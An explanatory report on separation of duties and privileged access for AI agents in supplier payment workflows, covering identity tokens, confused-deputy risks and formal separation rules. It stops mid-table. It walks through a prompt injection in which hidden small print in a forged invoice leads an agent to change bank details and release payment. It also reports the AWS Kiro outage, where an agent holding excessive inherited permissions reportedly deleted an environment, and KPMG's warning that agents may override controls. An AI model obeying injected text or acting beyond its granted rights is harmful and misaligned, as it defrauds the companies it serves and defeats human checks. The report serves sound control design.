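# Separation of duties and privileged access management for AI agents in business workflows

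## What the two controls do, and why AI agents strain them

Separation of duties, which accountants often call "segregation of duties", is the rule that different parties must perform certain steps of one transaction. Organisations use it so that no employee can carry out a payment from start to finish alone. Privileged access management is the practice of storing, granting, limiting, recording and withdrawing powerful access rights, such as the right to administer a database or release money from a company's bank account. Organisations use it to keep powerful accounts out of reach until somebody has a reason to use them.

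Both controls were designed for people and for programs whose steps a developer had fixed in advance. An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out through connected tools, so it fits neither description. In a finance department, the tools might read a mailbox, write to the accounting system or submit a payment file to the bank. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026), a short guide, describes an agent that does the three-way match, which compares an invoice with the purchase order and the record of delivery. It also describes an orchestrating agent that hands the matching, the research into discrepancies and the correspondence with the supplier to specialised agents, then routes the resolved case for final approval. An agent that another agent starts or instructs is a sub-agent. This handover is a form of delegation, in which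 one party gives another the authority to act on its behalf, usually within limits. A party is any person or agent that a separation rule counts as one performer.

### Separation of duties

The classic scheme divides a transaction into four functions: authorising it, recording it in the books, holding the asset (such as cash in a drawer or the power to move money out of an account), and reconciling the books with an independent record such as a bank statement. Published lists differ a little. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) rulebook for federal managers, lists authority, custody and accounting. The University of Missouri System lists five duties because it includes managerial review.

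*Separation of Duties*, a Missouri Office of Administration guideline for state agencies, gives the usual case for separating duties. Nobody holds enough access to commit fraud alone, so a person who wants to commit it has to find an accomplice. A second operator will also often catch mistakes that the first one made or missed.

The argument about accomplices assumes that recruiting a human colleague is hard and risky, because the colleague may refuse or report the approach. Missouri's guideline treats collusion as much less likely than misconduct by one person, but gives no figures. GAO acknowledges that separation cannot absolutely stop managers from overriding controls, since two or more employees may act together.

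A second check reduces mistakes only to the extent that it is independent of the first. Suppose two clerks each miss 10 per cent of forged invoices. If they check independently, 1 per cent of forgeries get past both (0.1 × 0.1). If the second clerk signs off on the first one's conclusion without looking at the invoice, the figure stays at 10 per cent.

Small offices cannot always divide the work, and GAO lets managers design alternative controls where separation is impractical. The Massachusetts Office of the Comptroller's *How can you support segregation of duties with limited staff?* sets a minimum of "at least two sets of eyes", plus documented evidence that the second reviewer did the review. For separation of duties, a company that hands a whole process to one agent is in the same position as an office with one employee.

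Bookkeepers divided their work long before computers were used for it. In computer security, an early statement of the idea appears in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which sets out eight design principles for protecting stored data. Under one of these, separation of privilege, a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs only one. When different holders have the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise the information (page reproduced in *Principles*, a university lecture on computer security, Levchenko, 2017). Saltzer and Schroeder gave bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons as examples, and credited the computer scientist Roger Needham with seeing the principle's relevance to computers in 1973. They allowed the holders to be programs, organisations or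 individuals, so the principle does not require two humans. They also stated the principle of least privilege, that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job needs.

In April 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought accountants' concerns into data security. They argued that research had served the military's need for secrecy at the expense of integrity, the correctness of records, which mattered more to commerce. Their proposed policy rested on separation of duties, an audit trail and "well-formed transactions", fixed procedures that are the only permitted way to change the data. Researchers met that October in Waltham, Massachusetts, to discuss integrity policy, according to the *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* from the US National Institute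 of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Both principles are now controls in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards. Under AC-5, separation of duties, an organisation must identify which duties of individuals need separating and set up system access to match. Under AC-6, least privilege, it may allow only the access that users, "or processes acting on behalf of users", need for their assigned tasks. Because AC-6 covers programs as well as people, it plainly applies to agents. AC-5 refers to individuals and roles, and the text does not specify whether an agent can be one of the parties kept separate.

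### Privileged access management

Privileged access management applies least privilege to the accounts that could do the most harm. It usually starts with a credential vault, an encrypted store for the passwords and keys of powerful accounts, so that administrators don't have to know or keep them. To check out a credential, an administrator gives a reason and may need a colleague's approval. She then receives either the password or a connection that never reveals it. Access ends after a set time, such as an hour, and the vault then changes the password. Session recording captures her commands or screen while she has access. If the payroll server fails at night and no approver can be reached, a few named people can use emergency access, an otherwise sealed route that triggers an alarm and a later review.

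NIST covers privileged access management in several controls. Organisations restrict privileged accounts to designated personnel or roles, periodically review whether each holder still needs the privilege, and log every use of a privileged function. They can also limit an account's use to certain days, times of day or durations, and provide an audited override of access controls for situations such as a threat to human life.

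The requirement to submit a request at check-out is an example of what Saltzer and Schroeder call a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before gaining access. They valued such rules for creating "an opportunity for human judgment about the need for access". An administrator who has to write down why she wants access to the payment system at midnight may reconsider whether she needs it, and so may the colleague who reads her reason.

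None of this separates duties by itself. A vault can let an authorised user check out the supplier database in the morning and the payment system in the afternoon, unless a formal separation rule declares that the two powers conflict. The two controls overlap in what NIST calls dual authorisation, or two-person control, where a privileged command runs only after two authorised people approve it. NIST suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder.

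Programs also need powerful access. They usually get it through a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. Service accounts tend to carry standing privilege, a powerful right that the holder has all the time, because a program may run overnight, when nobody is available to approve a request. The alternative, just-in-time access, grants the right for one task and withdraws it afterwards. Service accounts also cause a problem when several programs share one, because the log shows which account was used but not which program acted. KPMG warns that agents on shared service accounts weaken the audit trail in this way.

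### Paying a supplier in five steps

The payment of a supplier shows both controls at work. It has five steps, and in a well-separated office different people perform them.

| Step | Main function | Typical performer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Change the supplier's bank details | Recording, with its own authorisation | A supplier-records clerk, plus a colleague who confirms the change |
| 2. Enter the invoice | Recording | An accounts payable clerk |
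| 3. Approve payment | Authorising | The manager whose budget bears the cost |
| 4. Release payment | Holding the asset | Treasury staff |
| 5. Reconcile | Reconciling | An accountant with no part in steps 1 to 4 |

Step 1 is probably the most dangerous of the five, although it looks like routine clerical work. A clerk who can change a supplier's bank details alone needs no accomplice. He can put in his own account number, and his honest colleagues will then enter and approve the supplier's next genuine invoice and release the payment to him. An audit report from the City of College Station, Texas, found that some employees could both enter and approve changes to supplier records, including bank details. The report suggested removing editing rights from anyone who approves changes, but cautioned that such fixes may reduce staff efficiency.

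For the middle steps, the Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts sets a rule for state agencies that ideally nobody should be able to enter or alter a payment and then release it. Step 5 exists because hidden theft can go on for years, and someone who both releases and reconciles payments can hide it. According to BDO's *Modernizing Segregation of Duties*, a 2026 webcast page from the accounting firm, the point of separation is that nobody should be able to start a transaction, approve it, execute it and then hide it. BDO adds that the steps often run through different systems, so a user with no conflict inside any single system may still influence several stages. An agent with tools for the mailbox, the accounting system and the bank is such a user.

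Suppose a company gives one agent access to all five steps and the goal of paying suppliers promptly. A forged invoice arrives by email under a real supplier's name, requesting payment to a new bank account. It includes a line of small print instructing any software that processes the invoice to update the supplier's record first and to treat the invoice as approved under an existing contract.

If the agent obeys that line, the forger has carried out a prompt injection, which means he has placed text in material the agent reads and the agent has wrongly followed it as an instruction. The agent changes the bank details, enters the invoice, approves it because of the supposed contract and releases the money. When the agent then reconciles the accounts, the ledger and the bank statement agree because the payment did leave the bank, so it marks the item as settled. An honest accountant making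 only that comparison would have passed it too. To catch the fraud, she would have needed a different record, such as the supplier's own statement of what it had billed.

The forgery could succeed without the small print, because an agent may accept the new account number as true, as many clerks have done. When duties are separated among staff, the same document has to get past people who know different things. The supplier-records clerk can call the phone number already on file, and the budget holder knows whether anyone ordered the goods. If one agent handles every step, the forger has to deceive it only once, because every later step relies on the account number it accepted. The two-key principle was meant to ensure that a single deception would not be enough.

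How often an agent falls for such a document depends on the model and the safeguards around it. Whatever the rate, the arrangement is weak because there is no second party to catch the failures.

Ordinary privileged access management does little to stop this attack. Nobody stole a password, and the vault issues each credential to an agent that has permission to use it. The agent can justify its check-out request with a fluent, specific reason taken from the forged invoice. A one-hour limit doesn't prevent a job that takes minutes, and a reviewer who opens the session recording after the money has gone sees five permitted actions. KPMG advises treating agents as privileged system actors, with least-privilege access, traceable actions and a way for people to intervene or shut them down. Of these measures, least privilege is the one that would have protected the supplier's record, because an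 agent without the right to change bank details cannot change them, whatever it reads.

### What differs from older automation

Long before language models existed, companies automated payments with programs that ran several of the five steps under one service account. This was tolerable because duties were separated among the people who made the program. GAO suggests dividing the design, testing and implementation of new systems among different people, so that no individual controls all the critical stages. A fixed program then continues to behave as it did when it was tested.

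A conventional payment program also handles an invoice only as data. It copies the amount into the amount field and stores any remarks as text, without acting on them. The program can pay a false invoice, but it cannot respond to one by editing the supplier's record unless a developer wrote code to do that and someone let it into production. This restriction is close to what Clark and Wilson wanted from a well-formed transaction.

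An agent chooses its own steps as it works, so nobody has approved the exact sequence beforehand. KPMG describes agentic workflows as able to adapt their strategy and change course in pursuit of a high-level goal, and warns that agents trying to finish a task may exploit loopholes or override controls. Testing still helps, but it covers only a sample of the agent's behaviour, whereas a code review of conventional software can identify the possible branches.

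What an AI agent reads can also sway its choices. An agent processing an invoice may treat text in it as instructions, and outsiders write invoices. For organisations that rely on AI to inform or execute decisions, a footnote in GAO's standard directs managers to design controls over the data sources and the processing that follows. For a payments agent, those sources include the inbox.

Splitting the five steps among five sub-agents may not restore the separation of duties lost when one agent performs them all. KPMG worries that an agentic workflow combines separate roles into a single orchestrated process, and that agents running on the same model share its flaws, whereas a team of people would bring different perspectives. It adds that an agent may rely on another's faulty output because checking that output falls outside its own task. These are an accounting firm's judgements about potential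 risks, and its guide cites no incidents or tests to support them, though the reasoning is consistent with the two-clerk arithmetic.

How much an AI agent strains these controls depends on how much of the workflow it decides. A company can keep the order of steps in ordinary code and use a model only to read the invoice and fill in a form. KPMG tells managers to find out whether the actions between agents follow a programmed sequence or an agent decides the path. A programmed sequence preserves much of the old protection because the model cannot skip the approval, though it may still misread an account number or copy a false one.

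Agents can prepare work faster than people can review it, which strains even a well-designed separation of duties. An approver who spends two minutes on each payment can clear 240 in an eight-hour day. If agents prepare 2,000, she can let the queue grow or spend about 14 seconds on each, mostly confirming what the agent concluded. KPMG expects speed and coordination between agents to amplify errors, as a fault in one task spreads into other parts of the financial reporting process. By the time a month-end reconciliation finds the fault, an agent may have repeated it on every similar invoice since the previous reconciliation.

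## Whose identity the agent acts under

A payment system enforces separation of duties by blocking an approval when the approver's name matches the name of whoever entered the invoice. This check depends on the names being accurate, so a company that uses an agent to process invoices has to decide whose name the agent will use.

Suppose a company lets Ruth, an accounts payable clerk, enter invoices and Martin, whose budget bears the cost, approve them, but neither may do both. Both want an agent to do the routine work. The company can let the agent log in as the employee it is helping, run it under a service account shared with other programs, or give it its own identity, under which it acts for Ruth or Martin by delegation.

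| Arrangement | Name the payment system receives | What the log records | Breach that goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's login | Ruth | Ruth entered the invoice | The agent enters an invoice that Ruth knows nothing about |
| Shared service account | ap-automation | ap-automation entered the invoice | Ruth has the agent enter an invoice and then approve it |
| Own identity, with delegation | invoice-agent, acting for Ruth | invoice-agent entered the invoice for Ruth | A forged document misleads the agent while it works for Ruth |

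Running the agent under the employee's login takes the least effort. Ruth gives the agent her password, or starts it on her own computer, where it can use whatever she has open. The agent then has all her rights, including many that have nothing to do with invoices. Nobody reading the log can tell her work from the agent's, so Ruth gets the blame for any forged invoice the agent enters and can blame the agent for one she enters herself. This arrangement lacks non-repudiation, the security term for a person being unable to credibly deny something she did.

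NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, says people commonly give agents their own credentials, though it gives no figures. It warns that this is especially damaging where non-repudiation is a core requirement, as in financial transactions. If Ruth and Martin both share their logins with the agent, it can enter an invoice as Ruth and approve it as Martin, and the payment system will record two different names.

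A shared service account hides who made each request. If the payment system applies the separation rule to the account, it will stop Ruth from having the agent both enter and approve the same invoice. But it will also block a legitimate payment in which Ruth asked for the entry and Martin asked for the approval, because both steps are recorded under the same account. An administrator facing a queue of blocked payments can easily exempt the account from the rule. Ruth's two requests will then go through, and the payment system's log won't show that both came from her.

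When the agent has its own identity and acts under delegation, the payment system can check whether two steps involve the same person or the same agent. It can refuse an approval because both steps rely on Ruth's authority, or because the same agent is carrying out both, even for different people. The recorded names don't show whether Ruth wanted the result. If small print in a supplier's email has steered the agent, the log correctly records that invoice-agent acted for Ruth, and she may find out only when the real supplier complains.

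### The Kiro outage

An incident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business, shows how an agent can come to hold an employee's permissions. In December 2025, an engineer's work with Kiro, a coding tool AWS had launched that July, led to a 13-hour interruption, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The Financial Times broke the story on 19 February 2026, citing anonymous company sources. According to TechTarget, one of them said the agent had decided that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment".

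The newspaper article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites employees who said the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. It also reports that the engineers involved in the December incident and one other did not need a second person's approval before making changes, though they normally would.

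Amazon replied the next day. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The event affected only the cost-reporting tool AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 geographic regions, and brought no customer inquiries. Amazon also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The newspaper had already printed the company's narrower comment that the second incident had no impact on a "customer facing AWS service".

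Amazon's reply largely supports the employees' claim that the agent could do whatever the engineer's role allowed. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected". The dispute is over whether to call this an AI failure.

The claim about the missing second approval has weaker support. Amazon's statement neither confirms nor denies it, but lists "mandatory peer review for production access" among the safeguards added afterwards, which suggests that such review was not already compulsory for this kind of access. The Stack observed that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the new rule covers access by an agent.

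The company also stressed that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. That request presumably goes to the developer running the tool, so it would not involve a second person. Gizmodo reported that Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people, but the Financial Times wrote only that engineers' changes normally need a second approval.

Excessive permissions can become a larger risk when an agent inherits them from an engineer. Amazon is right that an engineer with too many permissions could have deleted the same environment by hand, but an engineer may hold an excessive right for years without thinking to use it. An agent looking for a way to finish its task is more likely to try it. NIST warns that agents with broad access may do unintended damage, such as deleting whole datasets or codebases.

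### The confused deputy

A different danger arises when the agent has more rights than the person instructing it, because that person can use the agent to do things they are not permitted to do themselves. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem.

Ruth, for example, has no right to change a supplier's bank details, but the agent does because it also works for the supplier-records team. She tells the agent that payments to one supplier keep bouncing and asks it to replace the account number with one she provides. The agent submits the change, and the supplier database accepts it after correctly confirming that the agent may edit bank details. Nobody checks whether Ruth may edit them.

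The person exploiting the agent doesn't need to work for the company. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content causes the agent to misuse the user's authority. A forger with no account at the company could do this by emailing an invoice with hidden instructions.

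*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the US National Security Agency and others, covers privilege risks and accountability risks under separate headings. The confused deputy problem belongs under both. According to TechInformed's summary of the guidance, the manipulated action runs under the agent's trusted identity, so the audit logs may look legitimate. Enterprise Security Tech reports a scenario from the guidance in which a compromised agent with excessive permissions approves payments or modifies contracts. These are scenarios rather than reported losses, but all they require is an agent with broad rights and a database that checks only the agent.

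The remedy is to check the person as well. For any request, the agent should be able to use only the rights that appear in all three of these sets:

*permitted actions = the person's rights ∩ the agent's rights ∩ the rights delegated for this task*

If Ruth may read supplier records and enter invoices, and the agent may do both and also edit supplier records and approve payments, the agent can only read records and enter invoices when it works for her. If she has only asked it to look up a supplier's address, the task limits it further to reading. It cannot edit the supplier's bank details for Ruth, but it can still do so for the supplier-records clerk.

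The formula is sometimes too strict, because companies often want a program to do things for employees that they aren't allowed to do directly. When Ruth enters an invoice, for example, the accounting system updates the company's total debts, a figure she has no right to edit. The safe way to allow this is to give the program one narrow operation with its own checks, since a general right to edit the ledger would recreate the problem. Such an operation is much like Clark and Wilson's well-formed transactions.

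An agent that runs on Ruth's own login cannot give her rights she lacks, which is an advantage. But someone who forges her instructions can still use her rights through the agent. With a shared service account, the payment system cannot reliably check whether Ruth is allowed to make a request, because the login does not show that the request came from her.

### A token that carries two names

To check both sets of rights, the payment system needs to receive both names in a form it can trust. A token usually carries them. It is a short piece of data, typically signed, that a program presents in place of a password. OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for issuing tokens to applications. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, extends the standard by defining how a program can swap the tokens it holds for a new one.

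A program can act for an employee through impersonation or delegation. A program that impersonates an employee presents a token with only the employee's name on it, so the system that receives the token can't tell the two apart. This is equivalent to using the employee's login, except that the token can expire quickly and cover only certain actions. Under delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the token identifies both the program and the employee.

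For Ruth and her agent, a delegated exchange could run as follows.

1. Ruth signs in. The company's authorisation server, which issues tokens, produces one about her. It can include an entry called "may_act" that names invoice-agent as eligible to act for her.
2. The agent proves its own identity and obtains a token about itself.
3. The agent sends both tokens to the authorisation server, stating which system it wants to use and what it wants to do there.
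4. The server validates both tokens, checks the request against its policy and the "may_act" entry, and issues a new token.
5. The agent presents the new token to the payment system, which checks it before accepting the invoice.

The contents of the new token might look like this. The values are invented, but the structure follows the standard's own example of delegation.

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
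  "aud": "payment-system",
  "exp": 1791367200,
  "scope": "invoice.enter",
  "sub": "ruth",
  "act": {
    "sub": "invoice-agent"
  }
}
```

The "sub" (subject) entry identifies Ruth, whose authority the agent is using. The "act" entry identifies the agent as the current actor. The issuer is the company's login service, and the audience, "aud", is the only system that should accept the token. The scope limits the agent to entering invoices. The expiry time, given in seconds since the start of 1970, is 10:00 UTC on 7 October 2026.

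A company can use token exchange (RFC 8693) without getting tokens that name both Ruth and the agent. If the agent sends only Ruth's token, the result can only be impersonation. If it also sends its own, the authorisation server's policy determines whether the new token names both. An auditor who hears that a company uses the standard should therefore ask to see one of its tokens.

Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them, and NIST warns that people often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. A thief who copies the token above can enter invoices until ten o'clock, and the log will attribute them to invoice-agent acting for Ruth. NIST points to a technique called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties a token to a cryptographic key so that a stolen copy is useless without the key.

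According to McGuinness (2026), different kinds of token also describe the actor inconsistently. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, his proposal as an individual engineer and not yet a standard, would make every token separate the registered application, the person who authorised the action and the actor who carried it out. If a company registers its invoice software once and runs 20 agents from it, the registration alone will not show which agent entered a forged invoice.

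### Shrinking rights at each hand-over

An agent that receives Ruth's authority may pass part of it to a sub-agent. Suppose invoice-agent asks matching-agent to compare an invoice with the purchase order. The standard lets the authorisation server record the hand-over by placing one "act" entry inside another:

```json
{
  "sub": "ruth",
  "scope": "purchase-order.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "matching-agent",
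    "act": {
      "sub": "invoice-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and earlier actors are nested inside it. Ruth's name stays at the top, however long the chain becomes.

Each hand-over should pass on only the rights the next task needs. Ruth may read purchase orders, read supplier records, enter invoices and write to suppliers. She delegates the first three rights to invoice-agent for an hour, and it passes only the right to read purchase orders to matching-agent, for five minutes. If a forged invoice deceives matching-agent, the forger can use it only to read purchase orders, for at most five minutes. Surapani and colleagues describe authority in a well-formed system as "monotonically attenuating", meaning it can stay the same or shrink at each step but never grow.

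Delegation does not always form a simple chain, since branches can split and merge. If matching-agent serves both Ruth and Martin, it should use a separate token for each request. A sub-agent that pooled their rights could do things that neither of them may do alone, and could be tricked into misusing those combined rights, which is known as the confused deputy problem.

RFC 8693 suggests narrow scopes and short lifetimes to protect against abuse, but it requires neither, so exchanging a token need not reduce the authority it carries. In the RFC's own example of delegation, the new token has the same scope as the user's original token and expires 59 minutes later. The exchange also creates no lasting link between the two tokens. If the company cancels Ruth's token because she has resigned, the agent's may keep working until it expires, unless someone has built a way to pass the cancellation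 on.

An agent can also get more access than it needs if it requests several rights at several systems in one token, because the standard treats this as a request for every right at every system. For example, an agent that needs to read the supplier database and write to the invoice ledger might request "read" and "write" for both. If the server agrees, the agent gets both rights at both systems, including permission to write to the supplier database, which holds the bank details. The agent could avoid this by requesting a separate token for each system, with only the right it needs there.

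Under the standard, a system that receives a token must base its access decision only on the top-level entries and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only", which limits where a company can enforce separation of duties. For example, invoice-agent might enter an invoice for Ruth. Martin then asks the same agent to handle his approvals, and it passes the job to approval-agent. The payment system compares Ruth and invoice-agent with Martin and approval-agent and finds no name in common. The nested entry shows that invoice-agent took part in both steps, but a system that follows the standard cannot refuse the payment for that reason. The company would have to enforce the separation earlier, at the authorisation server, where invoice-agent is still the current actor when it hands over the job.

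Newer specifications address some of these gaps. NIST mentions two of them, Rich Authorization Requests and Transaction Tokens. The first can replace a general scope such as "make payments" with a more specific one such as "pay this invoice, up to this amount". The second are meant to carry the details of an authorisation through a chain of people and agents, so that the authorisation narrows along the way.

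### NIST's questions and the response so far

From 5 February to 2 April 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds and documents example security systems, invited companies, agencies and researchers to comment on a possible project about agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) contains the center's questions.

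Some of the paper's questions are about an agent's identity, including which details are essential to it, whether it should last for one task or stay fixed, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. Others are about what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how to issue, update and revoke its keys.

Booth and colleagues' questions on authorisation are the most relevant to the supplier payment. They ask how an agent can prove its authority to perform a specific action, how to handle delegation when it acts "on behalf of" someone, and how to bind its identity to that of a human who approves its work. They also ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need. This is a problem for the hand-overs described above, because Ruth can delegate exactly the right permissions only if she knows in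 advance what the job involves.

The planned work would mostly apply existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, a framework for issuing cryptographic identities to running programs. It would cover agents inside an enterprise and at first exclude external agents from untrusted sources. The suggested use cases are office productivity, security operations and software development. Payments are not among them, and none of the questions mentions separation of duties.

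The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference talk announcement. In a post that draws on those comments, NIST states that agents need their own unique identifiers, credentials and rights, bound to the identity of the user or system operating them. NIST considers this achievable with existing protocols inside companies. It is less confident about consumer services, where a business may be unable to tell a customer from an agent using the customer's password.

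The project is still at an early stage. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the project's status as soliciting comments. The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI". The centre has published a summary of the responses on a resource hub and now takes feedback on a rolling basis, but it has not yet produced the practice guide that the concept paper named as the final deliverable. Galluzzo is due to explain on 10 November 2026 how the responses have shaped the planned demonstration.

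## Rules that keep conflicting steps apart

A token that names both Ruth and her agent lets the payment system identify who is behind a request. The system then needs a rule to decide whether they may take the requested step. Computer scientists have written such rules in several forms since the late 1980s. Some limit the rights a party may hold, some limit the rights it may use at one time, and some depend on what it has already done on the same payment. Others require a minimum number of parties to take part.

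### Four kinds of rule

Suppose *a* and *b* are conflicting steps, such as entering an invoice and approving its payment. A session is the time between login and logout or, for an agent, usually one run of a task.

| Kind of rule | Formal condition | What it means for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Static | No party *p* has {*a*, *b*} ⊆ rights(*p*) | She enters invoices, so she may never approve any |
| Dynamic | No session *s* has {*a*, *b*} ⊆ active(*s*) | She may hold both rights but must log out between using one and the other |
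| History-based | On every transaction *t*, performer(*a*, *t*) ≠ performer(*b*, *t*) | She may approve an invoice that Martin entered, but not one she entered herself |
| At least *k* parties | On every transaction *t*, at least *k* different parties perform the steps | She may do both, as long as enough other parties do the rest |

Some researchers use "dynamic separation of duties" to mean the session rule, and others use it to mean the rule about a single transaction. A software vendor that advertises it could mean either.

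Companies usually implement the static rule through roles, which are named bundles of rights for people who do the same job. An administrator declares two roles mutually exclusive, and the software prevents anyone from holding both. Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, catalogued the variants that earlier researchers had proposed and judged the static rule too rigid for real organisations. They argued that people often have legitimate reasons to act in both roles, and that a careful policy can make that safe.

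Some variants in their catalogue are stricter than a company would want, and others are much looser. Under an object-based rule, nobody may act twice on the same item, so the five-step supplier payment would need five parties. Under an operational rule, nobody may hold roles that together cover the whole task. An agent could have the rights to change the bank details, enter the invoice, approve it and release the money, as long as it could not also reconcile the accounts. Simon and Zurko's definition of a history-based rule has the same gap when a process has more than two steps, because it only forbids one user from performing every step on the same item. The version in the table is stricter because it lists the pairs of steps that conflict.

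The fourth kind of rule counts parties. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri (2007), in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, gave its static form a precise definition. If a task needs the permissions *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, at least *k* users are necessary when

*for every group G of k − 1 users, the combined rights of G do not include all of p₁, …, pₙ.*

An example borrowed from Clark and Wilson has four steps: ordering goods, recording the invoice, verifying the delivery and authorising payment. The policy requires at least three people to carry out the four steps and forbids anyone from both ordering goods and authorising payment. In one imagined company, Alice can verify deliveries and authorise payments, while Bob can order goods and record invoices. Neither can both order goods and authorise payment, but together they can complete all four steps, so the company breaks the three-person rule.

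A process can also involve enough parties but still let one of them perform conflicting steps. If an agent changes the bank details, enters the invoice and approves it, then one employee releases the payment and another reconciles it, the process satisfies a three-party rule even though the agent controlled every decision before the release. A company therefore needs to list the conflicting pairs as well as set a minimum number of parties.

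A rule that only counts parties also doesn't specify what kind they must be. Li and Wang (2008), in *Beyond Separation of Duty*, devised an algebra for adding qualifications. The ⊗ sign means that the users must be different, so an employee who fits two descriptions still counts once. All ⊗ All ⊗ All requires any three users, and Manager ⊔ (Clerk ⊗ Clerk) requires either one manager or two clerks. A company that wanted three parties, including at least one person, could write Human ⊗ All ⊗ All.

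Adding agents does not necessarily help to meet a requirement that several of them act together. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) notes that a newly started agent may just hold the same authority as an existing one, without increasing the number that must act together.

### Why fixed roles suit agents badly

Simon and Zurko's objection to static rules applies more strongly to agents. A company may want one agent to enter invoices for Ruth in the morning and handle approvals for Martin in the afternoon. Under a static rule, the company would have to limit the agent to one of these jobs or run a separate agent for each, even if the agent never approved an invoice it had entered.

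Static rules also assume that rights rarely change. Li and colleagues describe an employee, Bob, who places an order while he has the right to do so. An administrator then replaces that right with the right to authorise payments. Bob can now pay against his own order, although he never held both rights at once. For an employee this might happen after a promotion, but an agent with just-in-time access may gain and lose rights several times a day, so the same problem could arise with any payment still in progress. Li and colleagues suggest clearing unfinished transactions before withdrawing a right, or keeping a history for them.

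Rules that keep conflicting roles apart can also fail when a role's permissions change. If an administrator gives the invoice-entry role a new tool that can also approve payments, every agent in that role can enter and approve the same invoice. The software reports no violation because no agent has two conflicting roles. Li and colleagues warn against treating the exclusion between roles as the policy itself, because a change in permissions can defeat the exclusion's purpose while leaving it intact.

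Limiting a party to one role per session does not solve this either. Li and colleagues point out that a user can do the first step in one session, close it, and finish the task alone in another. They conclude that session rules serve least privilege, because they limit what a party can do at any one moment, but do not enforce separation of duties at all. Switching sessions takes an employee at least some effort, whereas an agent platform may routinely start a new session for every task.

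Static rules still have the advantage that an agent that has never been given the right to release money cannot release it, even if the payment system's history is wrong or missing. A company could reasonably use a static rule for its most dangerous pair of steps, such as changing bank details and releasing payments, and history-based rules for the rest. It may have to build the history-based rules itself because, according to Li and colleagues, the only constraints in the 2004 ANSI standard for role-based access control are static and session-based exclusions.

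### Letting the payment carry its history

Sandhu (1988), in *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties*, proposed attaching to each item a short expression that lists the steps it may go through. As people carry out the steps, their names replace the roles, and the expression becomes a history. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, compares this with a paper form, which carries its signatures with it. His example is a voucher for a cheque:

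```
Before:                  After two steps:
prepare • clerk          prepare • Tom
approve • supervisor     approve • Dick
issue   • clerk          issue   • clerk
```

If Tom now tries to issue the cheque, the system blocks him because his name is already on the voucher. He can still issue cheques for vouchers that other clerks prepared. This suits an agent well because what it may do depends on what it has already done to the voucher, so no administrator has to predict its work for the month. Sandhu's version requires a different person for every step, but a company can relax this by listing only the pairs of steps that conflict.

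An agent may change a supplier's bank details weeks before the next invoice arrives, so a history filed under the invoice number will not include the change. Sandhu anticipated a version of this problem when he distinguished short-lived items, such as vouchers, from long-lived ones, such as accounts. He noted that Dick should not approve cheques for an account he had created. To enforce this, the system has to check the account's history as well as the voucher's. For a supplier payment, it must follow the link from the invoice to the supplier record and check who last changed the account number.

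Batches can break the link in the same way. If an agent enters 300 invoices and then asks to approve a payment run containing all of them, a history filed under the run's number will be empty, so the check has to cover each invoice in the run.

With those links in place, the check itself is short:

```
Account A asks to perform step S on payment P.

1. Find the party behind A. If there is none on file, refuse.
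2. Collect the earlier steps on P and on the records P depends on.
3. Replace each account in that history with the party behind it.
4. If a step that must come before S is missing, refuse.
5. If the party behind A performed a step that conflicts with S, refuse.
6. Otherwise allow S and add it to the history.
```

Step 4 of the check covers the order of events. In Simon and Zurko's purchase order example, an approver may act only after somebody else has created the order. They describe the history as a three-dimensional table of users, actions and items, with a mark wherever a user has performed an action on an item. A rule can also require approvals from two different people by refusing anyone who has already approved the same order.

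A delegated token names two parties, the person and the agent, so the payment system has to run the check on both.

The payment system must also run steps 2 to 6 as one indivisible operation. Otherwise, if an agent submits an entry and an approval at the same moment, the system may check each against the history before recording the other, and allow both. An employee clicking through two screens is unlikely to cause this, but agents often make several requests in parallel.

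### The supplier payment as a graph

A company can find out how many parties a payment needs by drawing a dot for each of the five steps and a line between any two that conflict. If each party is a colour, the aim is then the same as in the well-known graph colouring puzzle, which is to colour the dots with as few colours as possible so that no line joins two of the same colour.

Suppose the company lists six conflicts: 1-2, 1-3, 1-4, 2-3, 3-4 and 4-5.

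| Step | Conflicts with steps | One valid allocation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Change the supplier's bank details | 2, 3, 4 | Party A |
| 2. Enter the invoice | 1, 3 | Party B |
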